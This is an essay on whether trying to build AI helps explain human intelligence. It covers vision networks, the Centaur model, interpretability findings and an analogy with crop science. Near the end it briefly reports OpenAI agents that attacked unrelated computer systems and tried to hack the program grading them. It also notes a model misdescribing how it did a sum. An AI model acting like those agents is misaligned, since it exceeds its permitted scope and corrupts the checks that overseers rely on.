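A machine that its makers can't explain could still help us explain a brain, if the two solve a problem in the same way. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found early evidence that some neural networks might recognise objects the way brains do. They showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on random backgrounds, and recorded from two areas of the visual cortex. They also trained networks to recognise objects on different pictures, without any brain data. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the activity in one network layer to the site's responses to some of the pictures, then tested how well the same weights predicted its responses to the rest.

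The top layer of the best network tested accounted for about half of the explainable variation in neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, an area monkeys rely on to recognise objects. A middle layer predicted responses at an earlier stage of visual processing about as well. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them to. Perhaps object recognition has only a few good solutions, and evolution and training found similar ones.

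Bowers, Malhotra and several colleagues argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that matches like this are weak evidence. Suppose an object's shape and surface texture point to the same category in 90 per cent of a set of pictures. A network that uses only texture will agree with a shape-detecting neuron 90 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell from the pictures where they agree that the two work differently.

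In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and neural networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, using doctored pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time and a standard network's 22 per cent. By 2023 a much larger network from Google had reached 87 per cent, so a preference for texture isn't built into all such networks. But the earlier standard networks had looked like good models of vision until an experiment separated shape from texture.

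Bowers and Malhotra also wrote that deep networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". In their reply to commentators, Bowers and colleagues listed findings that a model of human vision should explain. People don't notice the blind spot in each eye because the brain fills it in. They see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and move their eyes about three times a second. Some people with brain damage can't identify an object but can still reach out and grasp it. The 2014 networks explain none of this, so they can't be models of human vision as a whole. They could still be right about the first fraction of a second of recognising an object, which is all they were meant to cover.

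### Centaur

A later project tried to model human choices in general. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. A transcript might explain that there are two slot machines, then list each choice a person made and what it paid. They trained Centaur to predict each choice from everything that came before it.

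Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights alone. As *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* explains, they used a technique called low-rank adaptation. Beside a large grid of weights *W*, it adds a correction made by multiplying two thin grids, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A grid with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million weights. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the correction has 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers to train, or about 0.2 per cent as many. So most of what Centaur can do comes from Llama's earlier training on text, and the correction shifts the model's output towards what people do in experiments.

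*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the model, reports that Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. On average, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice was about 0.13 higher, so where a specialised model gave that choice a probability of 0.50, Centaur would typically give it about 0.57. Its predictions also remained good when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option game.

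A model might do this well because it can predict any regular behaviour, human or not. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) reports a test of this using a game in which players try to anticipate each other. The model Centaur predicted people's moves 64 per cent of the time but artificial players' moves only 35 per cent of the time, so what it had learned was fairly specific to people.

Critics soon found that Centaur could behave in ways people do not. In tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, described in a *Science* news report (O'Grady, 2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and with the right prompt it gave a reaction time of one millisecond. The reaction time is less worrying, since Centaur works with text and has no reactions that could be timed. The digit recall matters more because limited memory affects how people reason about almost everything.

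*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur could stand in for a human participant, and concluded that it could not yet do so reliably. Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. For example, if someone repeats their previous button press on 90 per cent of trials, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right 90 per cent of the time, as long as it is given the person's real previous choice before each prediction. If the model has to make all the choices itself, it will press the same button forever. Centaur is far more sophisticated than this model, but its high scores came mostly from predicting people's next choices.

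### Tide tables

Even a model that passed all these tests might not explain anything. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Olivia Guest compares models like Centaur to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. In the nineteenth century, William Thomson worked out how to predict a harbour's tides by adding together waves with different periods. He knew the periods from astronomy, but had to get the waves' heights from past measurements in that harbour. Someone with only the table couldn't work out how the tides would change if the Moon were closer or a breakwater closed off part of the bay. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

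Centaur is more flexible than a printed table, since a researcher can describe an experiment that nobody has run and see what Centaur predicts. It can also show where a theory falls short. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes how Binz and colleagues used it to improve a theory of how people choose between two products after seeing several experts' ratings. The starting theory, which another language model had suggested, was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the theory did not. In many of these, people had sided with the better experts even when those experts were outnumbered. So the researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of what the number of positive ratings and the best expert's rating each suggested. The new theory,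 which can be stated in one sentence, predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

Human data alone would have been less useful, because people's choices are partly random. When a theory predicts a choice incorrectly, the theory may be wrong or the person may have made a mistake. If Centaur predicted the same choice correctly, the choice probably followed a pattern that the theory had missed.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) went longer without involving people. AI agents designed fifty experiments, Centaur simulated 25 participants in each, and the agents formed theories from the simulated choices. The researchers then tested those theories in ten experiments with real people and found that such theories can hold for humans too. All of this supports the usefulness claim. But Centaur would have very little information about people without the 60,000 who took part in the original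 experiments.

### What larger models can teach psychologists

Psychologists usually study one ability at a time, using a simple task. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a post on the blog Infinite Faculty, Andrew Lampinen argues that this can mislead them, because learners with rich, varied experience may solve a problem quite differently from learners who have seen only a toy version of it.

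In 2023, Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues trained networks to find the rule behind a short list of number pairs and apply it to a new number. A network trained on only a few rules treated every new list as if it followed one of them. Networks trained on more than a certain number of rules could also work out new ones, almost as well as the best possible method. The task was the same in both cases, so anyone who had tested only the first kind of network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what such networks can learn.

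Another experiment of this kind bears on an old argument about whether children are born with some grammar. Some linguists have argued that they must be, because they hear too little evidence to learn it all. For example, English speakers accept "a beautiful five days" but not "a five beautiful days", though most people rarely hear such phrases. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained language models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, after deleting every phrase of this type. The models still rated the correct order as more likely. They had apparently learned it from related phrases such as "a few days", and they learned it better when those phrases were more varied. No one could run this experiment on a child, who would have to grow up without hearing the phrase. The results show that a learner can acquire this rule without examples of it and without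 an inborn grammar, though they don't prove that children learn it the same way.

In the comments on Lampinen's post, one of the critics of vision networks defended simple experiments, arguing that participants already have a lifetime of rich experience, so a simple test can reveal the solution their brains arrived at. The critic also pointed out that most language models learn from far more words than any person hears, and suggested that people must therefore start with some built-in knowledge that the models lack. Both points are fair, though the second doesn't apply to Misra and Mahowald's models. Lampinen's argument is strongest against theories that researchers have tested only on programs built for a single task.

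### A network that adds on a dial

The experiments described so far study a network much as psychologists study a person, by watching what it does. Interpretability researchers can also look inside a network, and more thoroughly than any neuroscientist can look inside a brain. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published a nearly complete explanation of a small network that had learned addition modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 is like moving round a dial with 113 marks, numbered from 0 to 112. Adding 30 to 100 means starting at 100 and moving 30 marks forward, past 112 to 0 and on to 17.

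The network had about 226,000 weights and was trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised those and failed on the rest. After thousands more passes through the same examples, it began to get the others right as well, although nobody had given it a method.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that some of the activity inside the network rose and fell in smooth waves as the input number increased. From this they worked out what it does:

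1. It turns each input into positions on several dials. On dial *k*, each step of 1 turns the hand through an angle *w* = 360*k*/113 degrees, and the network stores the position of *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the two inputs using a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a similar rule for sines. This gives the position of the sum without adding *a* and *b* directly.
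3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) on each dial, and adds up the scores.
4. It picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. The right answer therefore scores 1 on every dial. The network they studied most closely used five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 30, giving the dials equal weight, three of the possible answers score as follows:

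| Dial (*k*) | Answer 17 (right) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first dial alone, 25 would be almost indistinguishable from 17. The other dials separate them, which is why the network needs several.

Finding waves inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses them. Jonas and Kording, for example, found spurious patterns in a video-game chip. To check, Nanda and colleagues altered the network. When they removed the waves belonging to one of the five dials, it made many more errors. When they removed everything except the five dials, it did slightly better than before, because leftovers from its early memorising had been interfering. They also followed the dials through training and found that they had been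 forming gradually for a long time before the network's answers suddenly improved.

This is explanatory understanding, but it came well after the network worked. Training such a network creates something that can add, but doesn't teach the person training it anything about sines and cosines.

The explanation doesn't cover every network that does this task. Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in design could lead a network to average the two positions on the dial instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The midpoint between two clock hands lies in the direction of half the sum of their angles, and the network calculates the answer from that direction. Zhong and colleagues called the multiplying method the clock and the averaging method the pizza. Both give the right answers, which illustrates van Rooij and colleagues' warning that nobody can identify a mechanism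 from behaviour alone.

### Tracing a large language model

Models that people use are hundreds of thousands of times bigger. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but in 2023 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

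Anthropic (2025) first finds what it calls features, then traces how they affect one another. To find features, the team trains a second network to imitate parts of the network being studied, using a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it".

In March 2025 the team used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. It answered Sacramento when they replaced the Texas features with ones for California. So the model had worked in two steps and hadn't just memorised an answer to the whole question.

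A language model added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations. One set of features estimated that the total was in the low nineties, another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That explanation came from text about arithmetic and had little to do with the method the model had used. Psychologists see the same problem in people, who often give confident but wrong accounts of why they did something.

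These examples were among the successes. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then covered only part of what the model was doing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how enthusiasm for features faded. Different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no evident connection to religion.

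### A second look at neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped popularise superposition, changed his mind. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to a neuron in an early image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had helped make it famous as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while round shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Those extra cases matter because a clever person can invent something that any two pictures have in common, but the V-shape explanation also predicts what else the neuron will respond to.

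Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He thinks neurons often gain related jobs as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that this figure isn't comparable with the 90 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to the older model and found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is a fairer comparison with the 1.7 per cent, although the tools and the standard for "one meaning" had changed.

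Two studies in November 2026 were more systematic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 35 billion weights. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. So at any moment the model's output depends mostly on a small share of its neurons. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. That test was fairly easy, because the alternatives were random passages, most of which would be unrelated to the description. The agents could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments, which is more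 impressive. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really do respond to a mix of unrelated things.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers, where it mostly kept its meaning.

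Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, had still taken the older view that neurons are mixtures of several concepts. The two views are partly compatible, since a neuron may take part in several computations over time but rarely in two unrelated ones at once.

Nanda, who by 2026 was leading interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He worries that researchers could know what individual neurons respond to without knowing what they do in combination. That seems right, since someone could learn what every transistor on a chip does and still have to discover that some of them form an adder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside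 the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for those laboratories' unpublished designs. But a reliable list of parts is a much better starting point than researchers thought they had in 2023. They got it by examining finished networks with better tools, because building the networks had not been enough.

### Is there a short theory to find?

These results are all partial, and people disagree about whether a compact theory of the whole is possible. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the only compact part of a language model is the recipe for training it. On this view, the recipe produces a huge collection of facts, habits and special rules, and a better science of the mind would not have made that collection simple.

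The participant compared TeX and Microsoft Word, two programs for preparing documents. TeX, which mathematicians use, has perhaps a hundred thousand lines of code, while Windows and Office, which includes Word, together have around 400 million. TeX can be short because its users have to learn its rules. Word lets people put almost anything anywhere, so its programmers had to provide for countless combinations. A language model has to handle whatever people write, so it should be more like Word.

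Others replied that researchers had already found clean structure inside large models, and gave the days of the week as one example. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that several language models arrange the days in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved a model's position on the circle, its answer changed to match. The circle works like the dials in the small network, but these models learned from ordinary text. Another participant pointed out that even Word relies on simple structures that its programmers reuse. A new programmer can learn those structures, look up details where necessary, and then change the program.

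The first participant accepted that people can understand individual parts of a model, but insisted that the whole has no short description. This must be true of some of the information in a model. A directory of a million random seven-digit phone numbers takes about 23 million bits to store, and no theory will shorten it. Language models contain a great deal of information like that, such as birthdays and the names of minor characters in novels. But understanding intelligence doesn't require a theory of such facts, so the important question is how much of a model's *skill* is like the directory and how much is like the dials.

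The same disagreement appears in Azerbayev's (2022) dialogue about the human genome. One character gives people a 95 per cent chance of working out an equivalent of the genome's method for producing intelligence, and the other gives them a 1 per cent chance. The second character concludes that people should build machines that find the method for themselves. Nobody had much evidence for either side in 2022. The circles and dials are evidence that at least some skills have short explanations, though researchers published the cases they could solve. The failures of feature maps are weaker evidence for the other side, because Cammarata's work suggests that some of the mess came from the tools.

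A subject can also have a short theory and a long catalogue of particulars. Natural selection explains why organisms fit their surroundings, but no one can deduce from it that giraffes exist. A theory of intelligence might likewise explain why learning produces certain kinds of structure without listing everything a particular mind has learned. At present the recipe for training a network is a poor substitute for such a theory, because it doesn't explain why one network learns the Clock algorithm for modular addition and another learns the Pizza algorithm.

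### One kind of machine, or minds in general?

Most of these findings are about particular AI systems. The network that learned modular addition used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, but another training run would settle on different ones. The results about neurons come from a few network designs and may not apply to the next one, let alone to brains.

Resemblances between language models and people also need careful interpretation, because the models learn from what people write. A model that makes a typically human reasoning mistake may have copied it from its training text, which would reveal little about why people make it. The random-label experiment and Misra and Mahowald's study apply more generally because they count against claims about what learners can't do. Whatever brains do, it is now hard to maintain that a learner able to memorise noise can't also generalise, or that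 nobody could learn "a beautiful five days" without hearing phrases like it.

A finding is more likely to be general if it appears in systems that have little in common. In 2021 OpenAI found a unit in its image network CLIP that responded to a photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* compares it to a neuron in a patient's brain that had responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. But CLIP had learned from pictures that people had captioned, so it was partly learning how people classify things.

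Image networks usually develop units in their first layer that resemble the edge-detecting neurons Hubel and Wiesel found in cats, though nobody designs them to. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a program small patches of photographs of natural scenes and asked it to describe each patch using as few active units as possible. The program had no labels or captions, and no task designed to resemble seeing, but its units became edge detectors much like the cat's. Natural scenes are full of edges, so a system that describes them economically tends to represent edges, whether it is a brain or a program. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings alone could not explain why cats have edge detectors. The program helped explain this even though it was nowhere near intelligent.

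## Where the comparison between farming and machine intelligence fails

Farming works as a counterexample to the general principle that nobody gets far in understanding a thing without trying to make it, however little wheat and minds have in common. The agriculture analogy is the further argument that the record of crop science gives us reason to think people can also understand intelligence without building it. This argument depends on how similar the two cases are.

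### What makes an analogy good evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they go round the Sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These similarities give little support to the conclusion unless moons and rotation have something to do with life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) discusses several proposed criteria for a good argument from analogy.

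Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports an inference only if the features the two cases share are causally connected to the inferred feature, and the new case lacks nothing essential to the known one. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

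Her causal condition is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but he had good reason to try the experiment. Paul Bartha's 2010 account requires only a clear connection of some kind in the known case, and no critical difference that would prevent that connection from holding in the new case.

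Crop science succeeded because researchers had working plants, could change one condition at a time and could measure the result. Lawes and Gilbert left nitrogen off one strip of wheat and weighed the grain. Calvin's team switched off the light and looked for the compound that built up. A difference between wheat and minds weakens the analogy if it removes one of these advantages. Some other differences don't weaken the analogy but do affect whether people should build intelligent machines.

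### Growing crops and growing networks

The 2014 reply contrasted understanding agriculture with creating a photosynthetic cell. But agriculture is a practice, while photosynthesis is a mechanism inside a leaf. The nearest practice for minds is teaching, so the matching claim is that people have learned a lot about teaching without building a brain. That is true, but someone who asks what intelligence is usually wants to know about the mechanism. A teacher can know that pupils remember more when they spread out their revision without knowing what changes in their brains.

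The analogy still holds despite its shift from practice to mechanism, which is a fault in the wording. The second participant could fix it by talking about photosynthesis throughout, since researchers worked out how leaves make sugar without building a photosynthetic cell.

Farming does closely resemble one part of AI, training. A farmer chooses the seed and fertiliser, a developer chooses the network design and data, and both then wait for the result. Both can improve their results through controlled comparisons without knowing what happens inside the plant or the network. A Victorian farmer could say how much wheat a sack of fertiliser would add but not how a leaf used it, and AI developers are in a similar position. If anything, this comparison counts against the claim that trying to create intelligence is sufficient for understanding it.

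A wheat seed contains machinery that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while an untrained neural network starts with random numbers. Farmers also can't return a plant to an earlier state, but developers save copies of a network as it trains and can restart from any of them with a single change. This makes a neural network a better subject for experiments than a wheat plant, and a far better one than a person.

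### Brains that nobody may take apart

The limits on experimenting with people weaken the analogy more than any other difference. Plant science succeeded in large part because researchers could change one thing at a time. Breeders can cross almost any two wheats and throw away the failures, and Calvin's team dropped algae into hot alcohol after a few seconds of photosynthesis. Nobody may treat people like this, and Milner learned so much from Henry Molaison because of an operation that surgeons stopped performing once they knew what it did to memory.

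It doesn't remove the advantage completely, because researchers can experiment on animals and, within limits, on patients who agree to it. Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain surgery to avoid damaging areas needed for speech. In 2016 Michael Long and colleagues reported using such operations to cool small patches of the brain's surface while patients spoke. Cooling Broca's area, a region long associated with speech, mostly changed the timing of speech, while cooling part of the motor cortex made the words less clear. The effects were temporary, and the tissue worked normally again once it warmed up.

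Such experiments are short, and surgeons can do them only where they have already opened the skull. They also help least with the abilities that set people apart, because no animal can stand in for a person in a study of algebra or grammar, as a monkey can in a study of recognising objects. Artificial networks are attractive here because researchers can delete phrases from a network's training text, as Misra and Mahowald did, without having to keep those phrases from a child.

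This is a strong argument for the usefulness claim. But a result about a network applies to people only if the two work in similar ways, and researchers need evidence from people to check that. Plant scientists didn't have this problem, because the wheat they grew in pots was the same plant they wanted to understand. The argument also doesn't establish the necessity claim. That would require a reason to think that direct studies of brains have nearly run out of things to discover, and the recent wiring diagrams suggest that they haven't.

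### Tonnes of grain and wrong turns in a maze

A farmer can weigh a harvest, while psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is. An experiment with rats shows why this matters. At Berkeley in the 1920s and 1930s, Robert Tryon counted the wrong turns that rats made in a maze, then bred the best with the best and the worst with the worst. After about seven generations the two lines hardly overlapped, and psychologists called them "maze-bright" and "maze-dull". In 1949 another psychologist tested their descendants on other tasks. The bright rats did no better than the dull rats on some of them, so they were not generally cleverer. They also seemed keener on food, the reward in Tryon's maze.

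A wheat breeder who selects for grain gets more grain, but when Tryon selected rats on one measure of intelligence, he got rats that were good at one maze. Similarly, a psychologist or an AI developer who improves a test score may have learned only about the test.

AI systems now do a great deal of skilled work, but people still argue about whether they are intelligent. The lack of an agreed measure of intelligence is a problem for people who build AI as well as for those who study brains, so it is no particular reason to think that understanding intelligence requires building it.

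People have also made progress before on things they couldn't yet measure properly. Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into a hundred equal steps. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44. Eighteenth-century physicists had no theory of temperature they could use to decide which was right. They improved their instruments and their theories together, and in 1848 William Thomson used Carnot's work to propose a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

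Researchers who study memory or learning can similarly start with narrower measures, such as how many words someone recalls after an hour. The analogy still holds despite this difference, but without a good measure it is harder to say whether understanding of intelligence has improved "significantly", as the 2014 assumption requires.

### Searle's rainstorm

Crop scientists use programs that simulate a field of wheat day by day from the weather, the soil and the variety. Such a program may predict a harvest of 8 tonnes, but it produces no wheat. Reasoning may be different, since a program that simulates someone doing a sum also does the sum.

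The philosopher John Searle objected to this line of thought in 1980. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He also noted that simulating the steps of photosynthesis produces no sugar.

Searle supported the objection with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rulebook to match the shapes to other shapes, copies those out and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person does what a computer does when it runs a program, but understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

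Searle's target was functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that a mental state's causal role defines it, whatever material plays that role. A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head and still not know what any word meant. Some critics think this person's brain would then contain a second mind that did understand, and the two sides still disagree.

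Much of this dispute is about meaning and consciousness, which we can set aside if intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Searle (2002) describes a person and a computer using the same long-division algorithm, the person consciously and the computer not. The computer's answer is just as useful. The rainstorm example is a good objection to the claim that a simulated mind would feel or understand, but not to the claim that it would solve problems.

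Plant scientists could in principle test a complete theory of wheat on a computer without making any wheat, but testing a complete theory of intelligence in the same way would probably create something intelligent. This difference weakens the analogy between farming and machine intelligence.

But the difference applies only to nearly complete models. Researchers can learn a great deal from partial ones, such as Shiu and colleagues' model of a fly's brain, long before they create anything intelligent.

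For anyone who fully accepts Searle's objection and thinks intelligence requires real understanding, this difference should disappear. Simulated thinking would then be no more real than a simulated leaf. That shouldn't reassure anyone worried about dangerous AI, since a program that plans a cyberattack well is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

### Minds that evolution never produced

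Wheat existed before anyone asked how it worked, but many possible kinds of mind have never existed. For example, a developer can run a thousand copies of an AI system on the same task, while a person can't be in two places at once. Studying people may therefore not show how those copies would treat one another.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a group of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei runs a rival company and was arguing for tighter safeguards, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

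A biologist might have suspected that copies would cooperate closely. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* measures how closely related they are. For full siblings *r* is ½, so *b* must be more than twice *c*. For identical copies *r* is 1, so *b* only has to be greater than *c*. But natural selection did not shape OpenAI's agents, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to them. It could have suggested a possibility, but only an experiment or an accident could show how these agents would behave.

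Plant scientists have faced such questions too. Wheat yields more grain than rye, but rye copes better with cold and poor soil. In the 1870s a Scottish botanist crossed the two and got sterile plants. In 1888 the German breeder Wilhelm Rimpau reported a fertile cross, the ancestor of the crop now called triticale. Nobody could have learned how well such a plant would grow by studying only wheat and rye. Erb's group built the CETCH cycle to answer a similar question about enzymes.

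This difference limits the analogy but doesn't overturn it. In both fields, people can learn how existing things work by studying natural specimens, but they often have to build something to find out what else is possible. Theory can also show some of what is possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built. But finding out how a new kind of mind will behave in detail usually requires an example to study. It is therefore plausible that understanding new kinds of minds in detail requires trying to create them, but much less plausible that understanding how people and animals manage to be intelligent does.

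### Knowledge that speeds building

Nobody had reason to fear that a better theory of photosynthesis would lead to a plant that people couldn't control. The first participant in the 2014 thread did fear something like this about intelligence, because understanding it might lead to more attempts to create it. Farming knowledge has not always been harmless, though. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States stockpiled spores of wheat stem rust as a weapon against enemy harvests.

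The history of machine vision gives some support to that fear. In 1959 and 1962 Hubel and Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the cat's visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge at a certain angle in a certain place, while complex cells respond to the same angle anywhere in a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell does this by combining the signals of many simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network with alternating layers of units modelled on simple and complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories trained a related design with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

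These convolutional networks use the same small detector all over a picture. Suppose the picture is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector looks at a square of 5 by 5 pixels. It needs 25 weights and fits in 96 × 96 = 9,216 positions. A network with a separate detector for every position would have to learn

9,216 × 25 = 230,400 weights

and would have to discover what an edge looks like thousands of times over. The shared detector has to learn it only once.

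The network that did so well on ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, so a discovery about brains did help people build capable machines. But that success came more than fifty years after Hubel and Wiesel's first paper. Much of what builders lacked in the meantime was enough labelled photographs and fast enough processors.

A more recent case progressed much faster. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. If a text has mentioned "Bennet Lawes" and "Bennet" appears again, an induction head makes "Lawes" more likely.

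At the end of 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small tests of this kind to improve an alternative to the transformer. State-space models process a text while updating a summary of fixed size, so long texts require less computation. Fu and colleagues found that existing versions were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing words. In one test, a model given a list such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then "a" should output "2". They redesigned the network to do both, and a version that kept two of the transformer's attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

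Interpretability research had thus contributed to a new design within about a year. The effect on AI as a whole was modest because transformers remained more common. Still, it is a clear example of people studying a network's inner workings and thereby helping others build a better one.

In November 2018, MIRI, which had run the 2014 reading group, announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. It did this partly because it worried that ideas meant to make AI safer could also help people build powerful AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be free to think without first worrying about who might use the results.

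Two years later MIRI said that its main private projects had made less progress than it had hoped. It had published so little that outsiders couldn't judge whether the ideas would have sped anything up, or whether someone else could have made them work. The decision is good evidence of what MIRI feared, but it doesn't show whether those fears were justified.

The main evidence on the other side is that recent progress has depended so much on scale. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, thanks to better methods. That is a gain of

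2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

Over much the same period, the computing that developers used for the largest training runs grew by roughly 4.5 times a year. The two gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms:

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 2.8) ≈ 0.59

By this rough calculation, about 60 per cent of the progress came from using more computing power. Ho and colleagues also attributed the larger share to computing in their own analysis. Much of the rest came from engineers trying out changes and keeping those that helped, which takes little understanding of intelligence. If builders need so little understanding, keeping it secret will delay them less.

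But developers were willing to pay for all that computing partly because researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model, its data and its computing grow. This simple finding explained very little about how intelligence works, but it gave developers a reason to spend far more, and it may have sped up AI more than any theory of the mind. Whether a discovery is dangerous therefore depends less on how deeply it explains intelligence than on how directly developers can use it.

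The long delay between Hubel and Wiesel's work and its use may also be a poor guide to the future. Amodei writes that since about the summer of 2026, AI systems' growing ability to help build their successors has been the main reason for faster progress. Systems that can test new designs quickly might put a discovery about brains to use within weeks.

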